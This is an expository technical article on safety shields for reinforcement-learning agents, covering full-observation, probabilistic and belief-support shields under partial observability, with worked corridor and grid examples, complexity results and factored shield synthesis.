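# Shielding reinforcement-learning agents that cannot see the true state or rely on fallible labels

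## What does a shield do, and what must it know?

A shield is a runtime filter that lets a reinforcement-learning agent take only actions that the shield can certify as safe. The agent learns by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. For a delivery drone or an aircraft on a taxiway, an error can mean a collision. Penalising collisions in the reward makes them rarer but does not rule them out, either during training or afterwards. Shielding therefore takes the safety requirement out of the reward and enforces it separately. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought the idea into reinforcement learning from formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses mathematical models to prove properties of systems.

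Most of the theory assumes that the shield receives the true state of the environment. A robot with a camera lacks this information, because several positions may look alike in its images and the neural network that turns those images into statements such as "the crossing is clear" is sometimes wrong. How much of the guarantee still holds depends on where the certificate comes from.

### The model and the specification

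The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, an initial state, a set of actions, and a transition function P, where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. This probability depends only on the current state and action. Reinforcement learning adds a reward function. A policy assigns a probability distribution over actions to each state, or to each history so far. The agent searches for a policy with a high expected total reward.

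A safety specification requires that something bad never happens. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard definition, in which any run that breaks the requirement starts with a finite "bad prefix", after which no continuation can satisfy the requirement. For example, "the drone never hits a building" is a safety specification, but "the drone eventually arrives" is not, because a drone that has not arrived yet may still do so.

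Specifications are written in terms of propositions, such as "collision" or "blocked", while the MDP consists only of states. The labelling function maps each state to the set of propositions that hold in it. In a simulator this is a lookup, but on a real robot a person or system has to decide from sensor data whether "blocked" holds.

Some requirements depend on past events, such as a rule that a valve must keep each setting for three seconds. An automaton can track this history by reading the labels one by one and moving to an error state once it has read a bad prefix. Pairing the states of the MDP with those of the automaton turns the requirement into an avoid specification, which says that a given set of bad states must never be entered.

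### Working backwards from the bad states

As an example, suppose a robot is on a row of five cells, A to E, with a wall to the left of A and a pit in E. The robot can go left, go right or stay. Cells A and B are dry, and the robot moves as commanded there. Cells C and D are icy and slope towards the pit. On the ice, a command to go right always works, but when the robot is commanded to go left or stay, it may slide one cell to the right instead. The specification is to avoid E.

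To compute the shield, an algorithm marks E as bad, then repeatedly marks any cell in which every action might lead to a marked cell. It marks D because every action there might end in E, then C because every action there might end in D. B stays unmarked because the robot can go left or stay without risking a marked cell. No other cell qualifies, so the search stops. The unmarked cells, A and B, form the winning region, which is the set of states from which some policy can satisfy the specification. Within that region, the shield allows an action if all its possible outcomes stay in the region. It allows every action in A. In B, which is three cells from the pit, it allows left and stay but forbids right.

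The procedure is the same on a larger model. Each round marks every state in which each action has at least one possible successor that is already marked, until a round adds no new states. Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as solving a game in which the environment plays against the agent, and note that the running time grows linearly with the size of the transition graph. The probabilities don't affect the marking, so D is marked whether the robot slides half the time or once in a million attempts.

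This construction ensures that every state in the winning region has at least one allowed action, because the search would otherwise have marked that state. An agent that starts there therefore never gets stuck, meaning that it never reaches a state where the shield allows no action. The shield also never blocks an action unnecessarily. Alshiekh and colleagues proved that for every blocked action, there is an environment consistent with the model and all observations so far in which taking that action creates a non-zero probability of violation, whatever the agent does next.

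The paper's example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The tank gains one to two litres a second when the valve is open and loses up to one litre a second through the outflow. The valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds, so the shield has to plan ahead. Combining the specification with the model gives a game with 602 states. The resulting shield prevents the agent from opening the valve once the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow can add six.

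### Applying the shield

In pre-shielding, the shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions to pick from. The list is usually a mask over the actions, and common learning algorithms such as proximal policy optimization and deep Q-learning have versions that accept one. In post-shielding, the agent picks freely and the shield replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. This works with any algorithm, and even with a policy that no longer learns.

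Replacing an action muddles the learning signal, because the reward comes from the substitute and not from the action the agent proposed. Koenighofer and colleagues advise assigning the reward to the action that the shield executed. Alshiekh and colleagues considered two other approaches, punishing the rejected action or crediting it with the substitute's reward. With either approach, the final policy may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

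In one demonstration, Koenighofer and colleagues trained a drone to deliver packages in a grid it shared with a second drone. In the shield's model, the second drone was trying to collide with the first. Over five training runs, the shielded agent never violated the specification and learned the task in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent took. The unshielded agent eventually reached a similar reward, but after many violations.

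### Absolute and probabilistic guarantees

The shield for the row of cells gives an absolute guarantee: under its assumptions the robot never reaches the pit. Such guarantees are not always to be had. If every action everywhere carries some tiny risk, the marking spreads over the whole state space and leaves nothing to allow. A probabilistic shield accepts a stated amount of risk instead. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of an action as the probability of reaching a bad state if the agent takes that action now and then behaves as safely as possible:

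risk(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · p(s′), summed over all next states s′,

where p(s′) is the lowest probability of reaching a bad state that any policy can achieve from s′. The shield allows the action if the risk does not exceed a threshold.

Suppose that the robot slides in one attempt out of ten. The safest policy on the ice is to keep going left. From D it falls into the pit at once with probability 0.1 and otherwise gets back to C, so p(D) = 0.1 + 0.9 · p(C). From C it slides to D with probability 0.1 and otherwise reaches dry floor, so p(C) = 0.1 · p(D). Solving the two equations gives about 0.110 for D and 0.011 for C. With a threshold of 0.05, the shield becomes more generous:

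| Cell | Lowest achievable risk | Absolute shield allows | Shield with threshold 0.05 allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (dry) | 0 | left, stay, right | left, stay, right |
| B (dry) | 0 | left, stay | left, stay, right |
| C (ice) | 0.011 | nothing | left, stay |
| D (ice) | 0.110 | nothing | nothing |

The robot is now allowed to step onto the ice. It could also get stuck, because a permitted move in C ends in D one time in ten, and in D every action exceeds the threshold. A system needs a fallback for such states. Pranger and Könighofer use the least risky action available, and Koenighofer and colleagues mention braking or landing.

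Allowing some risk can increase an agent's reward. In Koenighofer and colleagues' simulation of a drone in wind that had a 5 per cent chance of displacing it, a zero-risk shield sent the drone on a long detour around a building and lowered its final reward. Shields with risk thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 let it pass between the buildings at a slightly greater distance from the walls, and the agent learned faster and earned more reward than with the zero-risk shield or no shield. However, the threshold applies to each decision separately, and Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that standard shields of this kind do not keep the risk of a whole run below it.

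Building such shields used to require a lot of hand-written glue code. TempestPy, a Python library that Pranger and Könighofer presented in 2026, computes the risks from a model and a safety property before training starts. It then attaches the shield to any environment that follows the Gymnasium interface. Because it enumerates every state, it is limited to small state spaces.

### Three premises

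The absolute guarantee is that a run starting in the winning region never reaches a bad state, however poor the agent's learned policy. It holds if the model includes everything the environment can do, the shield has the true current state, and the labels are correct. A probabilistic shield gives a weaker guarantee and also requires correct transition probabilities.

The proof assumes that the environment conforms to the model. In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues solve, the agent's side wins automatically once the environment does something the model excludes, so the shield has to work only in environments that conform. The model may be coarser than reality or include events that never occur, which only makes the shield more cautious. But if the model omits something that can happen, the shield may allow unsafe actions. If the model of the row had described C as dry, the search would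 have marked only D, and the shield would have let the robot walk onto the ice at C.

Exact transition probabilities are seldom available. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues estimate a range for each probability from sampled transitions and compute the shield against the worst values in the range. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start with only the graph of possible transitions and estimate the probabilities while the agent explores. Both methods remove the need to know the exact probabilities, but neither helps a shield that has the wrong state.

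A full-observation shield (some papers write "perfect-perception shield") maps the true state to a set of allowed actions, so it needs as input at least the part of that state that matters for safety. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) defines perfect perception formally. Let ρ be the function that turns an observation into an estimate of the state. Perception is perfect if ρ(o) = s for every state s and every observation o that can occur in s. In the paper's example, an aircraft steers along a taxiway by camera, and ρ is a neural network. Perception is imperfect if the network misreads even one possible image.

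In the TempestPy library, this premise enters through a translation function, which the user supplies to turn each observation into a state of the model. If the observation contains the robot's coordinates, the function copies them. If the observation is a camera image, the function must infer the state from it, and the proof does not cover that inference. The library's own grid environments need no translation function because the library generates the formal model directly from the environment's definition, so experiments in them do not test the premise about the state.

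Koenighofer and colleagues state that a shield ensures that the agent never reaches a state labeled "collision", but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. The shield's computation uses the labels without checking them against the world.

### An ambiguous observation and a false label

The standard model for hidden states is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It adds to the MDP a set of observations and, for each state s and observation z, the probability O(z | s) of receiving z in s. The agent gets z and not s. What it can work out about the state is its belief, the probability distribution over states given all past actions and observations. After action a and observation z, the new belief in each state s′ is proportional to

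O(z | s′) · Σ P(s, a, s′) · b(s), summed over all states s,

where b is the old belief. The belief support is coarser. It is the set of states that still have positive probability, and as Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, observe, one can keep track of it from the graph of the POMDP alone, without knowing any probabilities.

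Suppose the robot on the row senses only the floor beneath it, always correctly, and starts in A with probability 0.8 and in B with probability 0.2. It observes "dry", which doesn't distinguish A from B, so the belief stays at 0.8 and 0.2, and the belief support is {A, B}. Going right is safe in A, but the absolute shield forbids it in B. A shield that uses the belief support must therefore forbid going right, while one that uses the belief can take into account that the move is unsafe with probability 0.2. Going left is safe in both cells and removes the uncertainty, because the robot ends up in A wherever it started.

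Suppose the robot now has a camera and a network that detects whether there is ice ahead. The robot is in B, and the network outputs "clear". This error is a missed hazard, where a dangerous state is labelled safe. The shield computes correctly from the wrong label and lets the robot step onto the ice. The opposite error, a false alarm in A, would only keep the robot out of B.

Caution over every cell the shield still considers possible protects the robot after the ambiguous "dry", because the true cell is among them, but not after the false "clear", which led the shield to rule out the true cell. Modelling the network's errors can turn the second problem into the first. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) treats the network's outputs as the observations of a POMDP in which each state can also produce a wrong output, and the probabilities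 O(z | s) form a perception model. The true state stays in the belief support as long as the model allows for every error the network can make. A shield that weighs likelihoods also needs measurements of how often each error occurs.

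## How can a shield keep an agent safe when several states look the same?

A shield can keep its absolute guarantee without seeing the state if it tracks every state the agent might be in and checks each action against all of them. Carr and colleagues combined such a shield with deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network represents the agent's policy or its estimates of future reward. The underlying theory comes from *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, in which Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020) computed winning regions for agents that cannot observe the state directly.

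A robot moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. A wall closes the left end, and cell 5 is a pit. The robot's camera shows the wall only from cell 1, while cells 2, 3 and 4 all produce the same blank image. The pit produces a distinct observation, but only after the robot has fallen in. Each command moves the robot exactly one cell left or right, except that going left in cell 1 leaves it in place. The robot starts in cell 2 or cell 3 and cannot tell which. The specification is to avoid cell 5.

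A full-observation shield for this corridor would block only going right in cell 4. This robot can't use that shield because cell 4 looks the same as cells 2 and 3.

### Tracking the possible states

The belief support starts as the set of states in which the agent may begin, without those that its first observation excludes. After each action a and observation z, the shield replaces the current support B with

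B′ = {s′ : O(z | s′) > 0, and P(s, a, s′) > 0 for some s in B}.

*Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) gives the rule in this form. *Optimal Cost Almost-sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues, 2014) splits it into two steps, first collecting every possible successor of the states in B and then keeping those that match the observation. In both versions, the update only checks whether a probability is zero.

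In the corridor, the first support is {2, 3}. If the robot goes right, it is in cell 3 or 4, which look the same, so the support becomes {3, 4}. If it goes left, it is in cell 1 or 2, which the camera can tell apart. The support becomes {1} if the camera shows the wall and {2} if the image is blank, so the robot's position is certain in both cases. A second move left brings the robot to cell 1 from either starting cell, where the camera shows the wall.

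The same blank image leaves {3, 4} as the possible states after a move right and {2} after a move left, so the shield has to take the history into account. The agent may need memory too. Junges and colleagues describe a small maze where three cells look alike. The middle one is directly above the goal, and the outer two are directly above traps. A robot that may be in either outer cell has to go north first. When it later comes down into the middle cell, it gets the same observation but has to continue south, so it needs a policy that uses more than the current observation.

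If the model is right, the support always contains the true state. The initial support contains it by assumption. If the true state s is in B and the agent takes action a, the next true state s′ is a successor with positive probability, and s′ can produce the observation z. So s′ meets both conditions of the update rule and is in B′. The safety guarantee depends on this argument, so errors in the model can break the guarantee.

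### Why the probabilities do not matter

Carr and colleagues consider both avoid specifications and reach-avoid specifications. The latter also require the agent to reach a goal state with probability one. A policy is winning from a belief if it satisfies the specification when the true state is distributed according to that belief. A belief is winning if some policy is winning from it.

Junges and colleagues use the fact that if a belief is winning, every other belief with the same support is winning too. The reason is visible in the formula for the probability of reaching a bad state. For a fixed policy and a belief b,

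Pr(b, bad) = Σ b(s) · Pr(s, bad), summed over all states s in the support,

where Pr(s, bad) is the probability of reaching a bad state when the true state is s. The policy cannot depend on the hidden state, so the same policy appears in every term. A sum of non-negative terms is zero only if every term is zero. The weights b(s) are all positive, so the policy has zero risk from the belief exactly when it has zero risk from each state in the support. The same reasoning covers the goal. A weighted average of probabilities equals one only if each of them equals one.

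When the support is {3, 4} in the corridor, a robot that goes right falls with probability 0.5 if the two cells are equally likely, and with probability 0.001 if it is almost certainly in cell 3. Both risks are above zero, so going right violates the specification under both beliefs. A robot that keeps going left has no risk of falling under either belief.

The exact transition probabilities do not matter either, for a similar reason. The probability of a path to the pit is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so it is positive if they all are, however small. The exact values also do not affect whether the robot reaches the goal with probability one. Suppose the command to go left works with probability p and otherwise leaves the robot in place. The robot could fail forever, but the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches zero for every positive p. Junges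 and colleagues point out that runs that never reach the goal may exist, as long as their total probability is zero. The exact probabilities do matter if the specification tolerates some risk.

The support is also too coarse for some requirements about what happens infinitely often. *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample with two states and a single observation, so the agent never learns which state it is in. The system reaches the second state with probability one, and no policy can meet the requirement that it eventually stop visiting that state. From the second step on, the support contains both states. A support-based analysis must give this set a single label, and one natural labelling leads to the wrong conclusion that the requirement can be met. Belly and colleagues obtain exact results for some classes of POMDPs in which, with probability one,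 the agent learns its exact state infinitely often. Carr and colleagues' shields need no such condition, because they cover only avoid and reach-avoid specifications.

### From supports to a shield

Since only the support matters, Junges and colleagues replace the hidden-state problem with a larger, fully visible one, an MDP whose states are the possible belief supports. An action leads from one support to another if some observation could cause that update. A support counts as bad if it contains any bad state, and as a goal only if all its states are goal states. For an avoid specification, the shield can then be computed by the same backward marking as in the icy row example, applied to supports instead of single cells. There are exponentially many supports, which limits the size of the problems this approach can handle.

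The shield maps each belief support to a set of allowed actions. Carr and colleagues define it so that taking any allowed action from a winning support leaves the agent with a winning support, whatever it observes next. They call a policy admissible if it takes only allowed actions.

The following supports can occur under the shield in the corridor. When an action can lead to two supports, the next observation determines which one occurs.

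| Belief support | After going left | After going right | Shield allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| {2, 3} | {1} or {2} | {3, 4} | left, right |
| {3, 4} | {2, 3} | {4} or {5} | left |
| {1} | {1} | {2} | left, right |
| {2} | {1} | {3} | left, right |
| {3} | {2} | {4} | left, right |
| {4} | {3} | {5} | left |

The shield lets the robot move right once from its starting position, then blocks a second move right because the robot might be in cell 4. If the robot started in cell 2, it is now in cell 3 and the second move would be harmless. A full-observation shield would allow it.

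The robot can regain this freedom by finding out where it is. If it goes left twice from the start, it must be in cell 1, and it may then go right three times before the shield intervenes. More information never makes a safe action unsafe. Junges and colleagues prove that every non-empty subset of a winning support is also winning, because the possible successors of the smaller set are among those of the larger one.

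The converse fails, because two states can each be winning while the set containing both is losing. Suppose a robot enters a room with two identical doors, one of which opens onto a lift shaft, and it can neither wait nor turn back. It could avoid the shaft if it knew which door was dangerous, but without that information either choice may be fatal.

It is therefore not enough to run a full-observation shield on every state in the support and allow only the actions permitted in all of them. That shield would let the robot enter the room, since both versions of the room are winning for a robot that can see the state. Once the robot is inside, no action is allowed in both states. The belief-support shield marks the pair of states as losing beforehand, so it blocks the entrance unless the robot can first find out which door is safe.

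For avoid specifications, Carr and colleagues state that every admissible policy is winning. Their proof shows that if the run starts in a winning support, each allowed action leads to another winning support, whatever the agent observes. A winning support contains no bad state, and the true state is always in the support, so the true state is never bad. The guarantee holds from the first random actions of training, as it does with a full-observation shield.

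Tracking the support is not enough by itself. Carr and colleagues also tested agents that received the support as an extra input but had no shield. They note that this input cannot ensure safety, because it summarises the past without showing what an action may lead to.

### Reaching a goal as well

Now suppose the robot must also reach a charging point in cell 1. The supports in the table are all still winning, since the robot can get there by going left. The shield therefore allows the same actions as before, but it cannot force the robot to make progress. The robot could go right from {2, 3} to {3, 4}, go left back to {2, 3}, and repeat this forever, avoiding the pit but never reaching the charger.

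The theorem for reach-avoid specifications excludes such behaviour by requiring the policy to be fair. A policy is fair if, in every situation it encounters infinitely often, it takes every allowed action infinitely often. Carr and colleagues state that every fair and admissible policy is winning. A policy that gives each allowed action a fixed positive probability is fair, and Junges and colleagues remark that most reinforcement-learning policies are therefore fair. The shuttling robot's policy is not fair, because the robot returns to {2, 3} infinitely often but never goes left from there.

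If the robot instead tosses a coin whenever both directions are allowed, it goes right from {2, 3} half the time. The probability of ten round trips in a row between {2, 3} and {3, 4} is 1 in 1,024, and the probability of shuttling forever is zero. The robot's time to reach the charger still has no upper limit. Carr and colleagues mention that one can compute shields for specifications with a deadline, which limit the number of steps.

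The proof for reach-avoid specifications requires the winning region to be what Junges and colleagues call productive, meaning that from every support in the region there is a finite path to the goal along which no action can lead out of the region. Once the policy is fixed, the process becomes a Markov chain. With probability one, a finite chain eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves, and it keeps returning to every state in that set. A fair policy keeps taking the actions along the path to the goal, so any such set must contain a goal state.

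*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) gives a shorter version of this result, in which an agent that stays in a productive winning region is guaranteed to satisfy the specification. Taken literally, this is too strong, because the shuttling robot stays in such a region forever without reaching the goal. The fairness condition also matters after training. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value no longer tries the alternatives, so it may lose the guarantee of reaching the goal, though it is still guaranteed never to enter a bad state.

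The theorem also needs a shield that leaves the paths to the goal open, which the formal definition does not guarantee. The definition limits what the shield may allow but does not require it to allow every safe action. A shield that permitted only "right" in {2, 3} and only "left" in {3, 4} would satisfy it. The robot would then have to move back and forth, and its policy would count as fair because it takes every allowed action. A shield meets the extra condition if it allows every action that keeps the support inside a productive region.

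A reach-avoid shield can be stricter than an avoid shield. Suppose cell 4 is deep mud that the robot can never leave. An avoid shield lets the robot drive into it, because a robot stuck in the mud never falls into the pit. If the robot must also reach the charger, {4} and {3, 4} are both losing, so the shield already blocks the first move right from {2, 3}.

### Why an avoid shield can leave the agent stuck

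Carr and colleagues warn that a shield for a pure avoid specification may block all actions. Such a shield would leave a robot in the corridor with no permitted action, even though it must still do something. Their definition permits this because it restricts only the actions that the shield allows, so a shield that allows none satisfies it. The theorem also still holds, because if there are no admissible policies, all of them are trivially winning.

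The shield in the table doesn't have this problem, because the backward marking leaves at least one allowed action in every winning support. The problem appears when the shield uses only part of the winning region. Finding all winning supports can take too long, so an algorithm may stop once it has found some.

Suppose the robot starts in cell 3 or 4, and the computed region contains {3, 4} but not {2, 3}, although both supports are winning. Going right from {3, 4} might end in the pit, and going left leads to {2, 3}, which the algorithm has not certified. The shield blocks both moves, so the robot is stuck even though it could have stayed safe forever from {3, 4}.

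Junges and colleagues call a region deadlock-free if every support in it has at least one action whose possible outcomes all stay inside the region. For an avoid specification, a deadlock-free region is enough, and the agent's policy doesn't have to be fair. A productive region is deadlock-free because a path to the goal has to begin with an action that stays in the region. Carr and colleagues used reach-avoid shields in their experiments, and these shields also kept the agents out of dead ends such as the mud.

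### What the partial model must contain

These computations depend only on whether a probability is positive, so the shield can work from a partial model that lists the possible transitions without their probabilities. Carr, Jansen and colleagues argue in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding for POMDPs*, an earlier version of the work, that requiring such a model is realistic in safety-critical engineering. Probabilities there may be rough estimates at best, but people often understand much better whether a transition can happen at all.

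How accurate the list has to be depends on the specification. Let P be the true transition function and P′ the one in the partial model. For a reach-avoid specification, the two must agree exactly on which transitions are possible:

P(s, a, s′) > 0 if and only if P′(s, a, s′) > 0.

For an avoid specification, the partial model must contain at least every real transition, but it may contain others:

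if P(s, a, s′) > 0, then P′(s, a, s′) > 0.

Under these conditions, a shield computed from the partial model is also a shield for the real environment. The second condition is that the partial model includes every transition that can really happen. The proof depends on this, because otherwise the true state could leave the support. The formal definition in the AAAI paper by Carr and colleagues states the condition correctly, but an informal sentence in the same paper reverses it, requiring every transition in the partial model to exist in reality. The formula in Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu's paper has the same reversal.

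| Error in the partial model | Guarantee of avoiding bad states | Guarantee of reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong positive probabilities | holds | holds for fair policies |
| Extra transition that never happens | holds | may fail |
| Missing transition that can happen | may fail | may fail |

An extra transition in the partial model can keep the robot from reaching its goal, as the mud shows. Suppose that in the model, a robot that tries to go left in cell 4 may either spin its wheels or get out to cell 3, but in reality it always spins its wheels. In the model, a robot that keeps trying gets out with probability one, so the shield lets it drive into the mud. The real robot still never falls into the pit, but it never reaches the charger either. In other cases an extra transition only makes the shield more cautious, sometimes so cautious that the starting support becomes losing.

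A missing transition is more dangerous. In the Obstacle grid that Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu use as an example, an agent that tries to move one cell slips with probability 0.1 and moves two. Suppose the corridor robot can slip this way when it goes right, but its partial model contains only the one-cell move. From {2, 3}, the shield predicts {3, 4} and allows the robot to go right. If the robot is in cell 3 and slips, it lands in the pit on its first move.

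The omission can also cause a fall on a later move. Suppose the robot has gone left until it saw the wall, so it is certainly in cell 1. It now goes right and slips to cell 3. The image is blank, as the model predicts, and the support becomes {2}, which no longer contains the true state. The robot goes right again without slipping and arrives in cell 4, while the support becomes {3}. Going right is safe from cell 3, so the shield allows it, and the robot drives from cell 4 into the pit without a second slip.

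An observation sometimes reveals the mistake in time. If the robot had turned back immediately after slipping, it would have moved from cell 3 to cell 2. The shield would have predicted cell 1, where the wall is visible, but the image would have been blank. No predicted state would have matched that observation, so the updated set would have been empty. An empty set proves that the model is wrong, but the theory defines the shield only for non-empty supports, so the designer has to decide separately what the robot should do.

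A correct partial model lists both the one-cell and the two-cell move. From {2, 3}, going right could end in cell 3, 4 or 5, so the shield blocks it straight away. The robot can still go left. If the blank image then shows that it is in cell 2, it may go right once, since even a slip takes it no further than cell 4.

### What the model assumes about observations

The theorems on partial models leave only the transition probabilities and rewards unspecified. Carr and colleagues assume that the partial model otherwise matches the real environment, including the possible starting states and the observation function O.

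Sensors can still be noisy, because the update rule uses O only to check whether a state can produce an observation. The exact probabilities in O do not affect the support. In one of Carr and colleagues' test environments, a rover receives noisy readings of its position and battery level. In their theory, Junges and colleagues assume that each state produces exactly one observation, but Chatterjee and colleagues show how to convert a noisy sensor to this form. They replace each state with one copy for each observation and move the sensor's randomness into the transitions between the copies.

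Suppose the camera in the corridor example sometimes misses the wall from cell 1. The converted model then has two versions of cell 1, one with the wall in view and one with a blank image. After one move left from {2, 3}, a blank image no longer proves that the robot is in cell 2, because it could also be in cell 1. After a second move left, the robot must be in cell 1 even if the image stays blank, because the wall stops it there whichever cell it started from.

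The guarantee fails if the robot receives an observation that the model treats as impossible in its current state. Suppose the robot starts in cell 3 and moves left to cell 2, where a reflection makes the camera detect the wall. In the model, the wall is visible only from cell 1, so the support becomes {1}. The shield then allows three moves right, and the third takes the robot from cell 4 into the pit, even though the transition graph is correct and the robot never slips.

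## How large a problem can be shielded this way, and what happens to learning?

A belief-support shield must be built from a record of whether each support the agent might reach is winning. A model with n states has up to 2ⁿ − 1 supports, because each state is either in the set or not and the set cannot be empty. Ten states give up to 1,023 supports. The smallest test environment in Carr and colleagues' learning experiments has 37 states, which could give about 137 billion.

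Observations reduce the number of possible supports, because every state in a support must be able to produce the observation the agent has just received. If each state produces a single observation, an observation shared by k states contributes 2ᵏ − 1 supports. The five-cell corridor has 31 non-empty sets of cells, but only cells 2, 3 and 4 look alike, so there are 1 + 1 + 7 = 9 supports, and only six of them occur under the shield. The computation a shield requires therefore depends heavily on how many states look the same, as well as on the total number of states.

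### Why no method is fast on every model

Tracking the support while the agent runs takes little computation. Each update compares every state in the current support with every possible successor, which takes at most n² checks. Most of the computation goes into working out in advance which supports are winning.

Junges and colleagues state that deciding whether any policy satisfies a reach-avoid specification from a given belief is EXPTIME-complete. This means that an algorithm can solve the problem in time exponential in the size of the input, and that the problem is as hard as any other that can be solved in exponential time. One such algorithm lists all the supports and works backwards through them, in time polynomial in the length of the list.

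Computing a shield is as hard as any problem in EXPTIME because a support can serve as memory. Suppose a POMDP has two states for each bit of a computer's memory, one for 0 and one for 1. A support with one state from each pair records the memory's contents, and the agent's actions can rewrite them step by step as a program would. Eighty states are enough for 40 bits, which have about a trillion possible settings. Some problems in EXPTIME provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so no method can compute these shields quickly for every model.

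Maximising reward is even harder than ensuring safety. Carr and colleagues point out that finding an optimal policy for a POMDP is undecidable in general, so no algorithm solves every case, even if the whole model is known. The safety question does have an algorithm that always finishes, because safety depends only on the supports of beliefs, and a POMDP has finitely many supports despite having infinitely many beliefs.

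### Finding winning supports with a satisfiability solver

Junges and colleagues tried two ways of computing winning regions. The direct one builds the MDP of supports and stores it as a decision diagram, which compresses it by merging repeated parts. In their experiments, this compression generally did not prevent exponential growth.

Their faster method uses a satisfiability (SAT) solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. The formula describes a memoryless policy, which chooses each action from the current observation alone, and requires it to reach the goal without entering a bad state. In the corridor with the charger in cell 1, one such policy is to go left whenever the image is blank. It succeeds from cells 2, 3 and 4, so {2, 3, 4} is winning, and so are its six smaller non-empty subsets. The solver doesn't need to examine these seven supports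 one by one. On a larger model this can avoid far more checks, because if a support with 30 states is winning, so are its more than a billion smaller non-empty subsets.

Many supports need a policy with memory, as in the maze with three cells that look alike. The method builds such a policy in rounds. In the maze, the first round can establish that the support containing only the middle cell is winning, because going south from there reaches the goal. The method then adds a shortcut to the formula, so that a policy also counts as successful if it reaches a support already known to be winning. In the next round, the solver can look for a policy that takes the agent from the outer cells to the middle one. Each round searches only for a simple policy, but the combined policy uses memory.

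Every support found this way is winning, but the method may miss some, in which case the shield is still safe but stricter than necessary. Junges and colleagues can make the search complete by allowing policies with more memory, though this makes it slower. They report that the method handles POMDPs with billions of supports. An earlier SAT method required the user to fix the amount of memory beforehand and returned a single policy for a single starting point. A single policy is enough to solve a planning problem but would make a poor shield, because a learning agent needs a large set of safe actions to explore.

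In Carr and colleagues' learning experiments, computing the shields with the SAT method took from 2 seconds for a model with 37 states to 167 seconds for one with 5,976. But the time depends on more than the number of states. In later tests by Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, the method took 1,510 seconds on a pursuit game with 10,368 states, but failed to finish within 100,000 seconds (about 28 hours) on a grid of traps with only 401. The agent in the grid can tell only whether it is in a trap, at the exit or somewhere else, so nearly all the grid's states look the same to it.

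### Dividing the model into parts

If a model is too large for one shield, its designer can divide it into parts and compute a winning region for each. In *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, Sheng, Parker and Feng tested this approach with an agent that plans instead of learning. The agent uses Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning (POMCP), which simulates many possible futures from the current belief before each step and picks the action with the best estimated return.

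They compared a centralised shield, computed from the whole model, with a factored shield, computed from its parts. They applied each in two ways. With prior pruning, the planner removes unsafe actions from the current step before it starts simulating. With on-the-fly backtracking, it also checks every later simulated step. Prior pruning lets a simulated agent take unsafe routes after the first step, so the planner may head for a route that the shield will later block.

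The example for the factored shield is a building with four rooms, where the goal is in room IV. The algorithm first computes the winning region of room IV. Exits that lead into this region from the neighboring rooms then count as goals, and the algorithm computes the winning regions of those rooms. It continues from room to room until nothing changes.

This procedure can miss winning states. Suppose a robot stands just inside room II, where every move further into the room risks a collision, but it can safely go back west into room I. From the last cell of room I, a move east returns it to its original cell with probability 0.8 and takes it one cell further with probability 0.2. That further cell has a safe path to the goal, and if the robot keeps trying, it reaches the cell with probability one. The centralised shield therefore classifies the robot's original cell as winning. The factored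 shield doesn't, because it can't certify that cell in room II until it has certified the cells to the west in room I, and certifying those requires the robot's original cell to be certified first.

Sheng and colleagues ran each method ten times on each of nine models. Without a shield, the planner entered unsafe states on all nine. With any of the four shield variants, it never entered an unsafe state, provided the shield could be computed within an hour. The centralised computation failed to finish on three models, the smallest of which had 1,081 states. The factored computation finished on all nine, including a rock-collecting task with 1.2 million states.

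The way the planner applied the shield made a large difference to its return. On a 9 × 9 grid where a rover has to refuel, the planner averaged 742 without a shield, 905 with the centralised shield and on-the-fly backtracking, and −262 with prior pruning. On the model with 1.2 million states, it earned 1,008 without a shield, 540 with the factored shield and backtracking, and −119 with the factored shield and pruning. The factored shield also increased planning time on that model from 0.9 seconds per step to between 1.3 and 1.4.

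These shields don't provide the absolute guarantee of a belief-support shield, because POMCP represents the belief by a sample of states called particles. A state that is possible but unlikely may be missing from the sample, and the shield then ignores it. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge this risk and argue that a large enough sample makes the planner safe. They started with 10,000 particles. If these are drawn independently, a state with probability 1 in 10,000 is missing about 37 per cent of the time. Tracking the exact support alongside the particles would keep the shield from missing such states.

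### Sub-shields and their borders

Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu brought the same idea to reinforcement learning. Each sub-model contains the states of one part of the full model, plus boundary states, which lie outside that part but can be reached from it in one step. Once the agent enters a boundary state, the sub-model treats it as staying there forever, because the neighbouring sub-model covers what happens next. A boundary state that is bad in the full model is also bad in the sub-model. Each sub-shield receives the section of the belief support that lies in its part, and the agent may take an action only if all the sub-shields allow it.

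For avoid specifications, they prove that no run allowed by all the sub-shields enters a bad state. Every possible next state appears in some sub-model, either as one of its own states or as a boundary state, so if that state is bad, some sub-shield blocks the step.

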